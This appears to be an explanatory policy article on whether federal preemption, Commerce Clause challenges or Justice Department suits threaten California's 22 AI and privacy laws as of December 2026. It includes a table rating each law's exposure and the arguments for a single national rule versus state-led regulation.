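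CBS News reported that the day after the accord, Newsom criticized Trump for not passing federal AI rules and left open the possibility of a special legislative session. According to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026), he still wanted lawmakers to act within 30 days in late November, because waiting for the next administration could add five or six months.

By December 2 that looked unlikely. Chris Micheli explained in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026) that the new legislature would meet for about two hours on December 7 and then recess until January 4, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Lawmakers will probably take up the proposals under Becerra.

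### Where things stand in December 2026

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the November midterms, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats in the new Congress. Bills the old Congress hasn't passed will lapse in early January. Obernolte said in September that a combined AI bill might be ready for a House vote in December, so a late attempt to pass it remained possible.

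The new Congress is unlikely to pass the broad preemption that Trump wants. But Democrats can't easily pass a strong federal law either, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them. So California's laws will probably take effect in January without a general federal override.

Even floor preemption could lead to lawsuits over which law protects people more. If Congress required large companies to put visible labels on AI pictures, for example, a judge might have to compare that rule with SB 1000, which covers companies of every size but requires only hidden labels.

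### May one state regulate the whole country?

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. The Supreme Court has long held that this power also limits state laws when Congress hasn't acted, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The doctrine mainly prevents states from favoring their own businesses. None of the 22 laws appears to do that, and many of the companies they regulate are Californian.

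Companies can make two other arguments, and xAI used both against Colorado, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). xAI argued that the law controlled conduct outside the state by covering any AI system that affected even one resident. It also argued that the law's burden on interstate commerce outweighed its local benefits, the test from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*.

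The Supreme Court weakened the argument about conduct outside the state in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever farmers raised them. Almost all pork sold in the state comes from elsewhere, so the ban affected farms across the country. All nine justices rejected a rule that would automatically invalidate state laws with such effects.

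The justices divided over the balancing test. They upheld the dismissal of the producers' case 5 to 4, but five of them thought the producers had plausibly described a substantial burden. One of the five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, still voted for California because she thought judges couldn't weigh economic costs against moral benefits.

An AI company might do better than the pork producers on that point, because a judge can more easily measure whether labels reduce fraud than weigh the moral value of treating pigs well. But the company would have to prove that the law's burden is clearly excessive in relation to its benefits, which is hard to do. A company in Texas that offers an image generator to Californians can add labels for everyone, add them only for Californians or leave the California market. A law that directly regulated a sale between two Texans would be much easier to challenge.

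### Which of the 22 laws are most exposed?

The ratings below are estimates based on the laws' texts and the federal proposals as they stood in early December.

| Laws | Existing federal statutes | Bills in Congress | Commerce Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 923, AB 883 (deletion) | Low; much federally regulated data is already exempt | High; the SECURE Data Act covers deletion and data brokers | Low; they protect Californians' data |
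| SB 690 (tracking lawsuits) | Low; it limits lawsuits | Low; the SECURE Data Act would limit them further | Low |
| AB 2561 (privacy settings) | Low | Medium; the SECURE Data Act might reach it | Low to medium; software is often the same nationwide |
| SB 354 (insurance) | Medium, for affiliate sharing | Medium; Congress may revise financial privacy law | Very low; Congress left insurance largely to the states |
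| AB 2246, AB 1709, AB 1856 (children online) | Medium; COPPA and Section 230 | Low under the AI bills; medium under the SECURE Data Act | Medium; platforms and operating systems are national |
| SB 1119, SB 867 (companion chatbots and toys) | Low | Low; the AI bills spare protections for minors | Low to medium |
| SB 1000, AB 2713 (content labels) | Low | Medium; the June draft would have overridden parts of the Act they amend | Medium; files cross state lines |
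| SB 813, AB 1405 (AI auditors) | Low | Medium; audits are a subject of the FRONTIER Act, but neither law makes developers hire an auditor | Low |
| SB 947, AB 1883, AB 1331 (workplaces) | Low to medium; federal labor law | Low; the AI bills spare rules on use | Low; they cover employees in California |
| AB 1979, SB 503 (health care) | Low for AB 1979; medium for SB 503 | Low for AB 1979; medium for SB 503's duties on developers | Low |
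| AB 1609, SB 1050, SB 1111 (customer service, advertising, replicas) | Low | Low | Low |

The child-safety exceptions in the AI bills wouldn't protect AB 2246's data rules from the SECURE Data Act, because that act has its own consent rules for teenagers' data.

SB 503 may be the Justice Department's most likely target. Like Colorado's original law, it requires developers and users of AI to look for foreseeable bias and reduce it. The department could repeat its equal-protection argument, or claim that the law makes software alter truthful answers. California would have a good response, because correcting a program that misses more cancers on dark skin makes its answers more accurate.

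SB 947 conflicts more with the White House's stated policy than with any law. A manager can generally fire someone on a hunch, but SB 947 requires the manager to corroborate a decision based mainly on software. The March proposal opposes that kind of extra burden on AI. AB 1979 fits the proposal better, since an unlicensed person may not practice medicine either.

First Amendment challenges are most likely against the children's laws. The disclosure rules in SB 1000, AB 2713, SB 1050 and AB 1609 are safer because they require only short factual statements.

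### One national rule, or states first?

Technology companies say they need one set of rules for products they sell everywhere. At a debate on December 1, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) warned that some states require companies to check users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it, and that such conflicts could drive smaller services out of some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The problem is real, but California has partly addressed it by having phones send only the user's age group.

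CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. This is weak evidence of what a patchwork of state laws costs, because the estimate relies on the association's own assumptions about how much those laws slow AI adoption. About $561 billion of the total is extra tax revenue from faster adoption.

Some Republicans also defend state laws, including Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative. He said at the same debate that states acted because Congress hadn't, and that they can test different approaches. He criticized a proposed three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". In June he and 202 other state lawmakers warned that companies would use such a limit in court to attack other state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

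The case for a national rule is strongest for things that work the same way everywhere, such as hidden labels, age signals from phones and safety tests of the largest AI models. It is much weaker for hospitals, insurers and workplaces, where companies already follow different state rules on many subjects.

Even where a single national rule makes sense, replacing state laws before Congress agrees on equally strong protections would leave people less protected. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections instead. Companies would then have less reason to fear stricter state laws, because states would have fewer gaps to fill. Companies may also have reason to compromise soon. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warned in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that preemption becomes harder as states adopt more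 differing laws.
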